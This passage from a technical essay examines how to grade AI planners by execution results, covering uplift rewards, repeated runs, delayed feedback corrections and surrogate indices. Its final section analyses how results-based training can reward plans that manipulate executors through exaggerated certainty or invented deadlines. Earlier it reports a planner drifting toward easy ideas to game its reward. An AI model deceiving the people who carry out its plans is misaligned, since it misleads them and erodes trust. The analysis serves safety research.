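The study also examined 100 failed attempts on the 25 least helpful plans. For both users and the AI agent, most failures came from carrying out a valid step badly rather than from a faulty step. One user, for example, had to multiply a price by the number of letters in "Jessica" and counted six letters instead of seven.

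A grader who saw only these records might blame the executors. Some of these plans were no doubt just unlucky, since the researchers picked them for their bad results. But those results were bad even after the model adjusted for skill, so the plans probably made mistakes more likely. One trivia question was which country invented the sport played by the Auckland Aces. The first plan used a single search to find this, and when one user tried it, the search tool led to an irrelevant page. The second plan split the search into two, and everyone who used it succeeded. If a grader marked the single search as a valid step badly executed, the plans' grades would not reflect the difference between them.

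### Results with and without the plan

With an AI agent as executor, developers can measure uplift on a single task by running the agent twice. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish*, used this to train a planner called EAGLET. Its plans guide agents through household chores, school science experiments and online shopping in text-based simulations. If r is the share of the task that the agent completes, the reward is

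R = 1 if r with the plan > r without it, and 0 otherwise,

multiplied by (1 + α)^(n − m), where n is the number of steps the agent took without the plan, m the number with it, and α is 0.2. A plan that turns a failure into a success and saves five steps earns 1.2⁵, or about 2.5.

Each plan goes to two executors, and the planner receives the sum of their rewards. Both executors are versions of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, but one is stronger because it has had extra training on these tasks. The researchers wanted both because a strong executor may succeed despite a bad plan, so its result alone is weak evidence about the plan. Using two versions of the same model also avoids other differences between them, such as how much text each can read.

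With EAGLET's plans, the weak executor's average score rose from 39.5 to 59.4 out of 100. GPT-5's rose from 84.5 to 88.1 even though GPT-5 took no part in the training, so the planner had learned something useful to executors other than the two it trained with. The researchers also trained the planner with other rewards and tested it on the household chores, with GPT-4.1 carrying out the plans.

| How the planner was trained | Score |
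|---|---|
| No planner | 75.5 |
| Imitation of example plans only | 79.6 |
| Then rewarded for uplift, strong executor only | 80.0 |
| Then rewarded for the weak executor's result, without a comparison | 81.5 |
| Then rewarded for uplift, weak executor only | 82.7 |
| Then rewarded for uplift, both executors | 84.0 |

The difference between 81.5 and 84.0 is about seven of the test's 274 tasks, which is modest evidence that the comparison helps. The strong executor on its own added almost nothing to imitation, which is consistent with a flaw in the reward. When the executor already completes the whole task alone, no plan can improve completion, so every plan earns 0, whether it would halve the number of steps or make the executor fail.

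The flaw can also favour the wrong plan when the executor fails some of the time. Suppose that a task is simply passed or failed, and that the executor succeeds with probability p₀ without the plan and p₁ with it. A plan earns the reward when the run without it fails and the run with it succeeds. If the runs are independent, and leaving out the factor for steps,

average reward = p₁ · (1 − p₀).

Weighting each executor's success rate with a plan by its failure rate without one gives little influence to an executor that seldom fails alone. Suppose a strong executor succeeds 90% of the time without a plan and a weak one 30%. Plan A raises the weak executor to 80% but lowers the strong one to 50%, and it scores 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.61. Plan B raises the weak executor to 70% and leaves the strong one at 90%. It scores only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.58, although it is clearly the better plan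 for the pair. Adding up the changes in success rate, p₁ − p₀, would instead give Plan A 0.1 and Plan B 0.4.

Before the planner learns from example plans, Si, Zhao and colleagues discard any that make either executor do worse. The reward that comes afterwards does not guard against harmful plans.

### Frozen executors and repeated runs

EAGLET's developers freeze both executors, meaning that they leave them unchanged while they train the planner. Improvement during training then has to come from the plans, because the executors aren't learning. But a single run with the plan and a single run without it still leave a lot to chance. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, reduce this noise by repeating the runs. In their system, TraceLift, the planner writes out how to solve a maths or programming problem, and a frozen executor reads this and produces the answer. The executor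 works K times with the planner's text and K times without it:

u = share of successes with the text − share without it.

The reward is then

0.5 · V + 0.5 · S · u,

where V is 1 if the executor's answer passes a check and 0 if not, and S is a score from 0 to 1 that another model gives to the quality of the reasoning. The second term is large only when the text is well reasoned and also helps the executor.

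For the model Qwen2.5-7B on programming problems, Han and colleagues report these average success rates:

| Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| V only | 52.28% |
| V and S, without uplift | 51.55% |
| S · u only, without V | 52.69% |
| Full reward | 54.89% |

Adding the quality score without the uplift gave slightly worse results than ignoring quality. Text can be coherent but too abstract for the executor to use, and a judge that sees only the text may miss this. The gain from the full reward doesn't seem to come from longer text, since the planner averaged 136 tokens with the full reward and 166 with V alone.

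Subtracting the executor's success rate without a plan can't explain the improvement by itself. Han and colleagues train with GRPO, which compares several plans for the same problem. That rate is the same for every plan, so subtracting it would lower all the rewards equally and leave the differences between them unchanged. The subtraction has an effect in TraceLift only because the reward then multiplies the difference by S. The extra runs may account for part of the gain, because they give the planner a less noisy measure of how well each plan works. Han and colleagues didn't test a variant that averages results without using the quality score, so the cause remains uncertain.

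Another odd result is that the success rate rose from 53.75% with one run (K = 1) to 54.89% with three, then fell to 53.18% with five. Han and colleagues suggest that averaging over five runs smooths away useful differences. But more runs only make the average of u less noisy and don't change its expected value, so variation between training sessions seems at least as likely an explanation.

Each district plan goes to a different team. Subtracting what that team would have achieved without a plan would therefore remove much of the noise from the results, but nobody can observe that baseline.

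### Planners crossed with executors

Chen, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Searcher*, keep execution out of the planner's grade entirely. Their system answers questions that take several searches. The planner breaks the question into smaller ones, and the reward measures how closely these match a breakdown written by a person:

reward = 2 × matching sub-questions / (sub-questions in the plan + sub-questions in the human version).

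If the plan has three sub-questions and two of them match the two in the human version, the reward is 4/5. The order of the sub-questions doesn't matter, and their wording matters little because a language model compares their meanings. The executor learns separately by imitating 14,604 worked examples of searching.

With this reward, a badly executed search can't lower a plan's grade. But a planner that found a better way to break up the question would lose marks, because the reward measures how closely the plan resembles the human version, not whether the plan worked. The reward is usable where people agree on what a correct plan looks like, and they rarely do for a vaccination campaign.

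The experiments in *APEX-Searcher* are more informative about the executor's share, because they combine trained and untrained planners with trained and untrained executors. These are the average scores over four sets of questions for a small model with 3 billion parameters:

| | Untrained executor | Trained executor |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained planner | 12.63 | 24.19 |
| Trained planner | 18.10 | 33.45 |

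Training the planner adds 5.5 points when the executor is untrained and 9.3 points when it is trained, so good plans help more when the executor can carry them out. Training both adds 20.8 points, and the table doesn't determine how much of this belongs to the planner. The planner's Shapley value, the average of its two contributions, gives it about 35% of the gain and leaves the executor 65%. This is a reasonable convention for dividing credit, but someone deciding whether to improve the planner needs to know which executor it will work with. With a larger, 7-billion-parameter model, the planner's two contributions were closer, at 3.4 and 4.1 points.

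### Nested runs

Repeated runs can also separate the effects of a planner's different decisions. In *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration*, Wu and Lu (2026) train a planner that directs a group of AI workers. The planner first divides a task into parts, then decides how the workers should collaborate on each part, for instance by having one worker do it alone or several debate it. During training, it divides each task in several ways and tries several ways of collaborating for each division.

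In the vaccination example, suppose the planner writes two outlines for a district and two staffing schemes for each. The schemes give rises of 10 and 4 points with the first outline, and 12 and 8 points with the second. The outlines average 7 and 10, so training favours the second. Each staffing scheme is scored only against the average for its own outline, so the scheme that gave 10 points gets +3 and the one that gave 8 gets −2. If training used only the four final results, it would reinforce the first outline whenever that outline was paired with its better scheme.

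The two-stage system averaged 49.6% over eight sets of tasks when both decisions shared a single grade, and 51.9% when each had its own. Wu and Lu gave all the trained variants the same number of runs, so the gain doesn't come from extra data. Further changing the reward to penalise heavy use of workers cut the average number of worker calls from 7.8 to 5.4 and lowered the score only to 51.5%.

This separates two choices by the planner, but not the planner's contribution from the workers' skill. A similar layout could address that, with plans on the outside and executors on the inside. If several randomly chosen districts carry out each plan, the spread of results within a plan measures noise, and the spread between plan averages measures noise plus differences in plan quality. With four districts per plan, the variance between plan averages in the vaccination example would be

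4 + 89/4 = 26.25.

Subtracting the noise leaves 4, the variance of plan quality that the shrinkage formula requires. But a country with 100 districts could try only 25 plans this way each year, and the estimate would have a standard error of about 8, so the ministry would need many years of results to tell how much its plans differ.

### How a weak executor shapes the planner

Keeping the executor fixed also keeps its limitations fixed. After their trial with human researchers, Si and colleagues proposed that AI agents could carry out research ideas instead, which would make results easy enough to obtain to use as rewards. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes an attempt at this, in which an automated system carried out a language model's ideas and the model learned from the results how to propose ideas.

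The model drifted towards simple ideas. Late in training, just two ideas made up 119 of the 128 sampled. The model's reasoning before each idea also became shorter. In the first 20 rounds of training, the executor carried out fewer of the ideas that came from the longest reasoning than from the shortest. Longer reasoning went with more complex ideas, so the model's reasoning may have become shorter because it could get a higher reward by thinking less and proposing something easy.

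The executor's weakness may not be the whole explanation, because reinforcement learning often narrows what language models produce, even on tasks without a separate executor. But the difference in completion rates gives the planner a clear incentive to avoid complicated ideas. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which also covers training on automated execution, describes an agent's failure to carry out promising ideas as noise in the reward. If complex ideas fail more often than simple ones, though, averaging won't remove the resulting bias against complex ideas.

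A human researcher might have managed many of the ideas that training removed, so whether removing them was a mistake depends on who will eventually carry out the ideas. *Continually self-improving AI* recommends more capable agents, which could use external tools and install new software. This would narrow the gap between the executor and a human researcher, though the planner would still learn to suit whatever executor the developers chose.

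### What carries over to people

A human executor's skill can't be held constant, because people learn as they work. Planorama's users, for example, became faster and more accurate as they answered more questions. A district team also learns from each year's campaign, and it can't repeat the same year without the plan for comparison.

Even Planorama has no fair measure of what users would have achieved alone. Users could decline the plan and write their own, and those who did were slower and less accurate. Balepur and colleagues take this as evidence that the plans help, but these users selected themselves, like the participants in the Illinois wellness programme.

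Estimating skill from past results is more practical, but the gain can be small. In the vaccination example, suppose the ministry has each team's results from five earlier years, with a different plan each year, and the team's strength hasn't changed. These records reduce the unexplained variance in team strength from 25 to about 9. The ministry then needs about 285 executions of each plan to detect a 2-point difference, compared with 349 before. Knowing every team's strength perfectly would only reduce this to 251, because outside events cause most of the noise. Skill estimates are much more valuable for short, frequent tasks such as packing boxes, where each person produces hundreds of results and chance events have less time to affect each one.

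A team with no track record could take a test. Wu and Lu rate each AI worker on a fixed set of trial tasks, then choose workers by their results on trials similar to the job. A ministry could likewise give every team the same small assignment, such as a stock count, before sending out the plans. The trial has to resemble the real work. When the trials included tasks from the same source as the real ones, workers chosen this way succeeded 70.2% of the time, against 68.3% for always using the best single worker. In a separate test without such trials, the figures were 75.5% and 75.3%, so the ratings barely helped.

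Alternatively, an AI agent can stand in for the people during training. The agent can be frozen and rerun, so all the techniques above become available, but the planner then learns what helps the agent, which may not be what helps people. In Planorama, the plan that worked better for an agent built on GPT-4o also worked better for users in 57.3% of the maths questions and 62.7% of the trivia questions. If both kinds of helpfulness are normally distributed, these figures correspond to correlations of about 0.23 and 0.39, so the agent's results would account for about 5% and 15% of the variation in which plan helped users more. The true figures are probably somewhat higher, because the measure of what helped users is noisy.

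Testing plans with an agent can introduce a bias that more runs don't remove. An agent that reads forty pages without getting tired will favour long plans every time, so more runs only give the planner more misleading evidence that long plans are good. A single real result is also unreliable. In the vaccination example, one result from a real district picks the better of two plans that differ by 2 points only 56% of the time. But a district's luck changes from one trial to the next, so averaging removes it.

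A newer agent would make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o, but it would not necessarily be a better stand-in for people, because the planner needs to learn where people make mistakes. Balepur and colleagues suggest instructing agents to imitate particular kinds of people, though they did not test this.

Developers can still use a stand-in without trusting it. To compare two versions of a planner, they could run the agent on a large number of plans from each version and have people carry out a random sample of them. For each version, they would then subtract the agent's average score on the sample from the human average, and add the difference to the agent's average score on all the plans. The corrected score is right on average even if the agent imitates people poorly, because the correction comes from human results. But with a correlation of 0.39, this method reduces the variance by at most 15%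 compared with using the human results alone.

For short tasks, paying people to carry out the plans may be simpler than using agents as stand-ins. The Planorama study cost $4,000, or about 90 cents per execution. Agents are most useful as stand-ins for work that would take a team months, but Planorama tested how closely they match people on tasks with a three-minute limit. Longer tasks give people more opportunities to get tired, lose interest or change the plan.

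## Results that arrive months or years later

A user in the Planorama study knew within three minutes whether a plan had worked. A vaccination plan takes a year to produce a result, and a plan for a new hospital may take ten. A longer wait adds noise because more outside events can affect the result. Suppose the ministry measures coverage after three years instead of one, and each year's outside events add an independent effect with a standard deviation of 8 points. The variance from outside events then rises from 64 to 192, and the number of executions of each plan needed to detect a 2-point difference between two plans rises from 349 to about 850. The team will probably also revise the plan over three years, so the result may partly reflect changes that the planner didn't write.

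Delay also leaves fewer rounds of training. A planner that waits a year for its results gets ten rounds in a decade. If the developers update it more often than that, using other data, the results describe an older version. With a new version every two months, a result that takes a year grades a plan from six versions ago. The grade is still accurate for that plan, but the REINFORCE update assumes that the current planner wrote it. The usual correction multiplies each result's contribution by

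π_now(P | x) / π_then(P | x),

the probability that the current version would write plan P, divided by the probability that the old version would. If the old version wrote a certain plan for 40% of such districts and the current one writes it for 10%, each result of that plan counts a quarter as much.

These weights can become extreme for whole documents. If the current version gives every token of a 1,000-token plan a 1% higher probability than the old version did, the weight is 1.01^1000, or about 21,000, and a single old plan can outweigh all the others. Developers can cap the weights, which introduces some bias, or calculate them for the plan's main choices instead of its exact wording.

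### The bias from training on finished cases

To avoid the wait, developers might train on whatever results are already in. Suppose that plan S succeeds 60% of the time, but its failures become clear at month 3 and its successes only at month 12. Plan T succeeds 30% of the time, and all its results are clear at month 3. If 100 districts start each plan in January, the records at the end of June look like this:

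| | Succeeded | Failed | Unfinished | Success rate among finished cases | Eventual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan S | 0 | 40 | 60 | 0% | 60% |
| Plan T | 30 | 70 | 0 | 30% | 30% |

Training on the finished cases makes T more likely and S less likely, although S succeeds twice as often. Counting unfinished cases as failures doesn't help, because S still scores 0%. Counting them as successes happens to give the right answer for S, but it would give 100% to any plan whose failures take a year to emerge. Training on finished cases also overrates plans that succeed quickly and fail slowly, because the first cases to finish are all successes.

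A steady flow of new plans can hide the problem. If the ministry starts 100 S plans every month, then after a year each month brings 40 failures from plans that began three months ago and 60 successes from plans that began twelve months ago, so the measured success rate is correct. But if the number of new S plans grows by 10% a month, the recent failures outnumber the older successes and the measured rate falls to 39%. If the number shrinks by 10% a month, the rate rises to 79%. Training could therefore alternate between discouraging and favoring S, because S looks worse than it is when the planner is increasing its use of S and better than it is when that use is declining.

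Developers can remove the bias by using only plans that started at least twelve months ago, but then they again have to wait a year for results.

### Correcting for unfinished cases

Online advertisers have the same problem. A click on an advert may lead to a purchase or other conversion weeks later, and advertisers get no signal when a customer decides not to buy. *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (2022) reports that about 59% of conversions in one benchmark dataset came on the first day, with the rest spread over a long period. Waiting 30 days for complete records makes predictions of conversions badly out of date.

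The standard correction comes from Chapelle's *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014). It estimates both the probability p that a case ever succeeds and how long successes take. Safari, Altman and Loughin (2017) write the model out in *Display advertising*. Delays follow an exponential distribution with rate λ, so a share e^(−λa) of the eventual successes is still to come at age a. The model is fitted by maximising the probability of the observed records, to which each case contributes one of two terms:

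success after a delay d: p · λ · e^(−λd)

no success by age a: (1 − p) + p · e^(−λa).

The second line adds up the two explanations for silence, which are that the case will never succeed and that it will succeed later. The probability that a silent case will still succeed is therefore

p · e^(−λa) / [(1 − p) + p · e^(−λa)].

If p is 60% and successes take six months on average, this probability is 36% at six months, 17% at a year and 3% at two years. Under this model, a case with no success yet is still undecided in its early months but is almost certainly a failure after two years.

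The correction is simpler when all the cases have the same age:

success rate so far = eventual success rate × share of eventual successes that have arrived.

If 20% of plans have succeeded by month 6, and half of all successes normally arrive by then, the eventual success rate is 40%. This calculation doesn't work for plan S at month 6, because S never succeeds before month 12 and both percentages are therefore zero whatever the eventual rate is. But if earlier records show that S never fails after month 3, 40 failures among 100 districts imply that the other 60 will succeed. Advertisers can't use this method because they don't observe their failures, but a ministry can if it records when plans fail as well as when they succeed.

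*Capturing Conversion Rate Fluctuation during Sales Promotions* (2023) notes that the corrections also often assume a stable pattern of delays, which a new plan can change. Suppose a new plan has the same eventual success rate as older plans, 40%, but all its successes arrive by month 6. A correction based on the older plans assumes that only half have arrived by then and estimates a rate of 80%. Training on that estimate rewards the planner for faster successes as if there were more of them.

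Safari and colleagues also list the assumption that a success can't be undone. That assumption is reasonable for most purchases but not for vaccination coverage, which can reach its target in June and drop below it by December as more children are born. For results like this, the ministry should define success by the level on a fixed date.

Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction* (Yoshikawa and Imai, 2018) estimates the shape of the delay distribution from the data, because real delays are often periodic and vary between cases. *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback* (Yasui and Fujita, 2020) reweights the training examples to allow for successes that haven't arrived yet.

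*TWICE* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) separates recent clicks from late conversions. Each click trains the main model once, after a short fixed wait, and conversions that arrive later update only the model of delays. Since those conversions come from clicks on many dates, the method adjusts for how many conversions each date's clicks should eventually produce. This deals with the distortion that growing numbers caused for plan S. In a live test on the video platform Kwai's advertising system, revenue rose by 1.9% and conversions by 2.1%. But that system handles billions of requests a day, enough to estimate delays separately for many groups of clicks. A ministry would probably have to use one delay curve for all its plans, and would then fail to notice if a plan changed how long results take to arrive.

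### The surrogate index

These corrections can't be made until some final results arrive. If the first results are years away, developers need an earlier grade. They could use approval given before execution or an early indicator, such as how many families attend clinics in the first three months.

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several indicators into a forecast of the final result. In words,

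surrogate index = average final result of past cases with the same early indicators and the same starting characteristics.

The developers estimate this relationship from older records that contain both the indicators and the final results. They then calculate the index for each district in a new experiment and compare the average index between plans. In the simplest version, past records might show that each extra point of clinic attendance at month 3 was associated with 0.6 more points of final coverage, and each extra point of newborn registration with 0.2 more. A plan that raises attendance by 4 points and registration by 5 would then have an estimated effect of 4 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.2 = 3.4 points.

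The method relies on three assumptions. The comparison between plans in the new experiment must be fair, which a lottery ensures. Indicators must relate to final results in the same way in the old records and the new experiment. Most importantly, the plan must affect the final result only through the indicators, and nothing unrecorded may influence both the indicators and the final result. For example, an energetic team may raise early attendance and final coverage separately, which makes attendance look more valuable than it is. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that such confounding leads to overestimates, and *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes an extension to address it.

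Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in California. In Riverside County, a lottery had assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. Over nine years the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2. The researchers tried to estimate this effect from Riverside's early results, without using its long-term results. They used data on 13,725 people in three other locations to learn how early records relate to later employment.

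| Quarters of early data | Effect on employment so far, points | Effect on surrogate index, points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

The effect on employment so far overstates the long-term effect because the programme's benefit was large at first and then faded. After six quarters, the index is close to the long-term effect, which could not be measured for another seven and a half years. Its estimate for earnings is also close, at $239 a quarter against a true effect of $249.

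This is a good result, but the index would be harder to use before the long-term outcome is known. It was far too low after one quarter and still a third too low after three, and a researcher waiting for the nine-year figure wouldn't know that six quarters were enough. Athey and colleagues suggest checking an index against intermediate results as they arrive, and building a library of indices that have worked in past studies.

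They also tested the assumptions on Riverside's full data. With indicators from a single quarter, the programme had an effect of 5.2 points that the indicators didn't explain. With six quarters, this fell to 0.4 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The assumption that the places were comparable failed, since people in Riverside worked about 1.1 points less than people elsewhere with the same early record. A constant difference like this makes the forecasts less accurate but cancels out in a comparison of Riverside's treatment and control groups, which may be why the estimate was still accurate. Without the assumption that the programme works only through the indicators, the six-quarter data are consistent with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points.

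### Training a planner on an indicator

A planner trained on a surrogate index would be designed to raise it, unlike the job-training programme. In an example from Athey and colleagues, clicks were correlated with purchases because past adverts were informative, but a clickbait advert gets clicks from people who have no interest in the product.

The vaccination index has the same weakness. Suppose one plan is to send reminders and register newborns, and another is to give families a gift at their first clinic visit. The gifts attract families who would have vaccinated their children later in the year anyway.

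| | Attendance at month 3 | Registration | Effect predicted by the index | True effect on coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders and registration | +4 | +5 | +3.4 | +3.4 |
| Gifts at first visit | +10 | 0 | +6.0 | 0 |

Training on the index favours plans that raise attendance with gifts. As more plans do this, attendance becomes a weaker predictor of coverage, and the index depends on that link. If the developers re-estimate the index from the newer plans, attendance will count for less, which also lowers the grade of plans whose higher attendance does improve coverage. Adding an indicator such as second visits would expose the use of gifts, but the planner may then learn to raise that indicator too.

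A plan can also get too little credit if it works in ways the early indicators don't measure. For example, a plan that spends its first three months training nurses may raise coverage by 3 points at the end of the year without any early change in attendance. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) says that effects that bypass the indicators are common in practice.

A surrogate index can still be a better target than raw early results. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compares policies for choosing which customers to target, with revenue over 18 months as the final outcome. A policy trained on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably beat the status quo, while one trained on the surrogate index performed similarly to one trained on the final outcome. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) cautions that the comparison between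 the latter two had little statistical power. The policies also had a limited choice of actions, whereas a planner that can write any plan has far more ways to raise an indicator.

### Early and late effects on online platforms

Sigerson and colleagues report on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. The experts largely agreed that it is rare for a change to help in the short run but harm in the long run, or the reverse. *PROXIMA* (2026) describes a study of 200 Netflix experiments in which forecasts from 14 days of data agreed with the 63-day results 95% of the time. The precision of launch decisions was lower, at 79%, so about one in five changes that the early data favoured would not have passed on the later data.

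The exceptions often involve quality. Facebook removed measures of content quality from its ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users saw about 0.4% more posts and other items and were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks but up after three months. Grading a planner on early activity would have rewarded the first change and penalized the second, although the later results were the opposite.

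The experts also found that a complicated index seldom beats the simplest indicator, an early measurement of the final result. Platforms mostly judge an indicator by whether it leads to the right launch decision. In the job-training data, the early measurement was nearly twice the true effect, but an estimate of 11.7 points leads to the same decision as one of 6.4. Training a model also uses the size of the effect, which can change over time. At Pinterest, a notification badge raised daily use by 7% at first and by 2.5% later, while at Pandora the effects of changing the number of adverts could more than double between two months and a year. Grading on early effects therefore favours plans whose benefits fade over plans whose benefits grow.

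Sigerson and colleagues recommend learning the index from experiments where possible, since ordinary records contain too many confounders. This takes at least as many long experiments as the index has indicators. Noise is another problem, because a mild rainy season in a plan's districts raises both early attendance and final coverage, so attendance seems to predict coverage even among equally good plans. One remedy is to split each plan's districts at random into two groups and compare the indicators from one group with the final results from the other. This works for events that affect districts separately, but not for weather that covers the whole country.

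Whatever index developers choose, they need to check it by following some plans to the end. A random sample is best, because a sample of the most promising plans would not show how the index fails on the others. Developers can then use the sample to correct the other plans' grades, as with an AI stand-in's scores. If there are enough results, they can do this separately for each type of plan.

### When executors rewrite the plan

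A year is long enough for a team to discover that its plan isn't working and change it. Suppose a district's expected rise in coverage is 8 points before the plan arrives. By the end of June attendance is poor, and the forecast is 5 points if the team carries on. The team then moves its clinics to the market, which raises the forecast to 9, and the final rise is 10 points. One way to split the credit is by the changes in the forecast:

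| Period | Forecast, points | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| First six months with the original plan | 8 → 5 | −3 |
| The team's revision | 5 → 9 | +4 |
| Last six months with the revised plan | 9 → 10 | +1 |

Training reinforces the original plan by 2 points if the plan gets credit for the whole result, and discourages it by 3 if the credit is split. The +2 is a fair but noisy measure of what happens when the ministry issues this plan to a team that is free to change it, and plan quality includes sensible adaptation. However, it also rewards the planner for bad clinic sites that a good team corrected. The −3 is more useful for teaching the planner where to put clinics, although it still includes the effects of the team's work and luck during the first half of the year.

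The answer changes if the original plan told the team to check attendance in June and move any clinic that drew few families. Moving the clinics is then part of following the plan, so the June forecast should already be 9 points. The plan gets +1 for the first half of the year, and the team gets no extra credit for moving the clinics. Without this rule, the planner would have no reason to anticipate problems in its plans.

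The split can be no more accurate than the forecasts, which usually depend on early indicators and share their weaknesses. A team that wants credit for its revision also has a reason to forecast poor results for the original plan, so it is better to calculate the forecasts by a fixed rule or get them from someone who doesn't gain from the answer.

Comparing districts that revised their plans with districts that didn't would be misleading, because teams tend to rewrite plans that are going badly. The ministry could instead hold a lottery among teams that ask to revise, as the car-parts retailer did with its merchants' overrides. If 40 teams ask, and the 20 that may revise at once average 11 points while the 20 that must continue average 7, the estimated value of revising is 4 points. With the noise in the vaccination example, the standard error of that estimate would be about 3 points, so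 one lottery of this size couldn't reliably show whether revising helps. It would also be wrong to make a team continue with a plan that is clearly failing or dangerous.

On platforms, too, long experiments often test a product that engineers keep changing. Sigerson and colleagues describe the result as the effect of a sequence of interventions. They say it is an open question how to isolate each change or find which changes depend on each other. Short experiments on single changes may help. In the vaccination case, moving the clinics may work only because the original plan had the team list every household. If so, there is no uniquely correct way to divide the credit between the plan and the revision.

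If the planner writes the revision itself, the developers can treat it as a new plan. The new plan's description of the district includes what has happened so far, and its baseline is the June forecast of 5 points. The developers then wait six months for a result instead of twelve.

All of this requires records made at the time. For each plan, the ministry should keep the planner's version, the information the planner received and the probability it gave to the plan it wrote, since the weights for old results can't be calculated without them. Each revision needs a date, an author, a reason and the forecasts made before and after it. Dates of success and failure are needed to correct for unfinished cases. Definitions need version numbers, because a change in how clinics count attendance could otherwise look like a change in the plans. Li and colleagues' advertising system does much of this.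 It stores each prediction when the click happens, never updates it, and keeps the definition of a conversion and the time limit under a single version.

Such a record lets the developers regrade old plans when they find a better method, without relying on anyone's memory of why a team moved its clinics.

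## Whether grading by results rewards plans that manage their executors

Plan quality includes the plan's effects on the people who carry it out, so a planner gets credit for a checklist that stops a team from forgetting the cool box. The planner would get the same kind of credit for an invented deadline that frightens the team into working weekends.

The argument that training on results encourages both has three premises:

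1. Results depend on how people execute the plan.
2. The way a plan is written affects how people execute it.
3. Training makes the planner more likely to write whatever has tended to raise results.

If all three premises hold, training makes the planner more likely to write things that improve execution, honestly or not. Few people would dispute that results depend on execution, and the Alibaba and Kenyan experiments showed that written advice can change what people do. The premise about training is the weakest because, although it is true on average for the methods described earlier, the effect may not appear with only a few noisy results.

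The argument holds if some of the plans the planner happens to write contain exaggerations and those plans do better, even if the planner doesn't understand manipulation or want anything.

### Three plans and the source of their gains

Suppose, as in the partial-adherence model, that a team either follows its plan or does what it would have done anyway, which gives it a 20% chance of meeting its vaccination target. If a share a of teams follow the plan, and those teams succeed with probability s, the overall success rate is

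a · s + (1 − a) · 20%.

Plan A is good advice that only half of the teams follow. Plan B is worse advice, but more teams follow it because it sounds more certain to work than it is. Plan C is plan A written more clearly.

| | Success if followed | Teams that follow it | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| Plan B, overstated certainty | 50% | 80% | 44% |
| Plan C, clearer version of A | 60% | 80% | 52% |

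Grading by results ranks B above A, although any team that follows B would do better following A. At these adherence rates, an exaggerated plan gets better results than A if it succeeds more than 45% of the time when followed, so exaggeration can make up for advice that is almost 15 points worse.

The difference between a plan p and a reference plan p₀ has two parts. Leaving out the averages over teams and chance, they are

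direct part = f(p, g(p₀)) − f(p₀, g(p₀))

executor-mediated gain = f(p, g(p)) − f(p, g(p₀)).

The direct part is the effect of the new plan if teams executed it as they would have executed the old one. The executor-mediated gain is what the change in their execution adds. If only half of the teams followed B, it would succeed 35% of the time, so compared with A its direct part is −5 points and its executor-mediated gain is +9. For C, the direct part is zero and the whole 12-point gain comes through the executor. (Changing adherence first and content second would give +12 and −8 for B. The split depends on the order, but B's lead comes from the exaggeration either way.)

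The results don't show whether a gain came from clarity or deception. If plan A kept its original wording but added a false claim that it works everywhere, and 80% of teams followed it as a result, it would succeed 52% of the time, the same as C.

Whether training reinforces B also depends on which other plans the planner writes. If it writes A and B equally often, the average success rate is 42% and B's advantage is +2 points. If it writes A, B and C equally often, the average is 45.3% and B's advantage is −1.3 points. Once the planner starts writing plans like C, training should therefore eventually eliminate B. This is reassuring because language models generally write clearly. But a plan as clear as C that also exaggerates might persuade 90% of teams, and it would then succeed 56% of the time. Exaggeration can therefore still raise the planner's grade as long as some teams ignore good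 advice.

### When an objective creates an incentive to control people

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give a general test for this kind of problem. They draw a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects, and mark the agent's decision and the utility it should maximise. In their example, a recommendation system chooses posts to get clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks on. The system may get more clicks by showing posts that stir up strong emotions, because emotional users may be easier to predict.

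Everitt and colleagues call this an instrumental control incentive. A planner has this incentive on execution if, for every optimal plan, the average result would change were the planner to use that plan while the team worked as it would have under some other plan. They note that this corresponds to Pearl's natural indirect effect, which here is the executor-mediated gain.

They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive on a variable X if and only if it contains a directed path

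decision → X → utility.

A planner graded on results can have an incentive to control execution, because the plan affects execution and execution affects the result. If either effect were absent, this incentive could not exist, whatever the probabilities and rewards. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes path-specific objectives, which are meant to remove the incentive by leaving the plan's effect through execution out of what the agent maximises.

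The criterion is easy to apply because it needs only the arrows in the diagram. But as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, the arrows can't show how strong the incentive is. They also don't distinguish good influence from bad, since plans B and C both work through execution and have the same diagram.

An incentive depends on what the best possible plans would do, and training may never find those plans. A planner learns from results to exaggerate only if it writes an exaggerated plan at some point and enough results come in to show that the plan did better. A planner may also influence people without any incentive to do so. It might use alarming language simply because the documents it learned from did, and Farquhar and colleagues warn that removing an incentive leaves such side effects in place. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) also distinguishes an intention, which concerns why an agent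 chose its policy, from a control incentive, which concerns whether optimal policies would benefit from control. A planner could learn to exaggerate without intending, in this sense, to deceive anyone.

### Which kinds of influence are acceptable

Part of a plan's purpose is to manage the people who carry it out, so the developers can't simply forbid influence over them. The methods range from unobjectionable to plainly deceptive.

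| Means | Example in a vaccination plan | How it may raise the result |
|---|---|---|
| Clear steps and checklists | A packing list for each clinic | The team forgets less |
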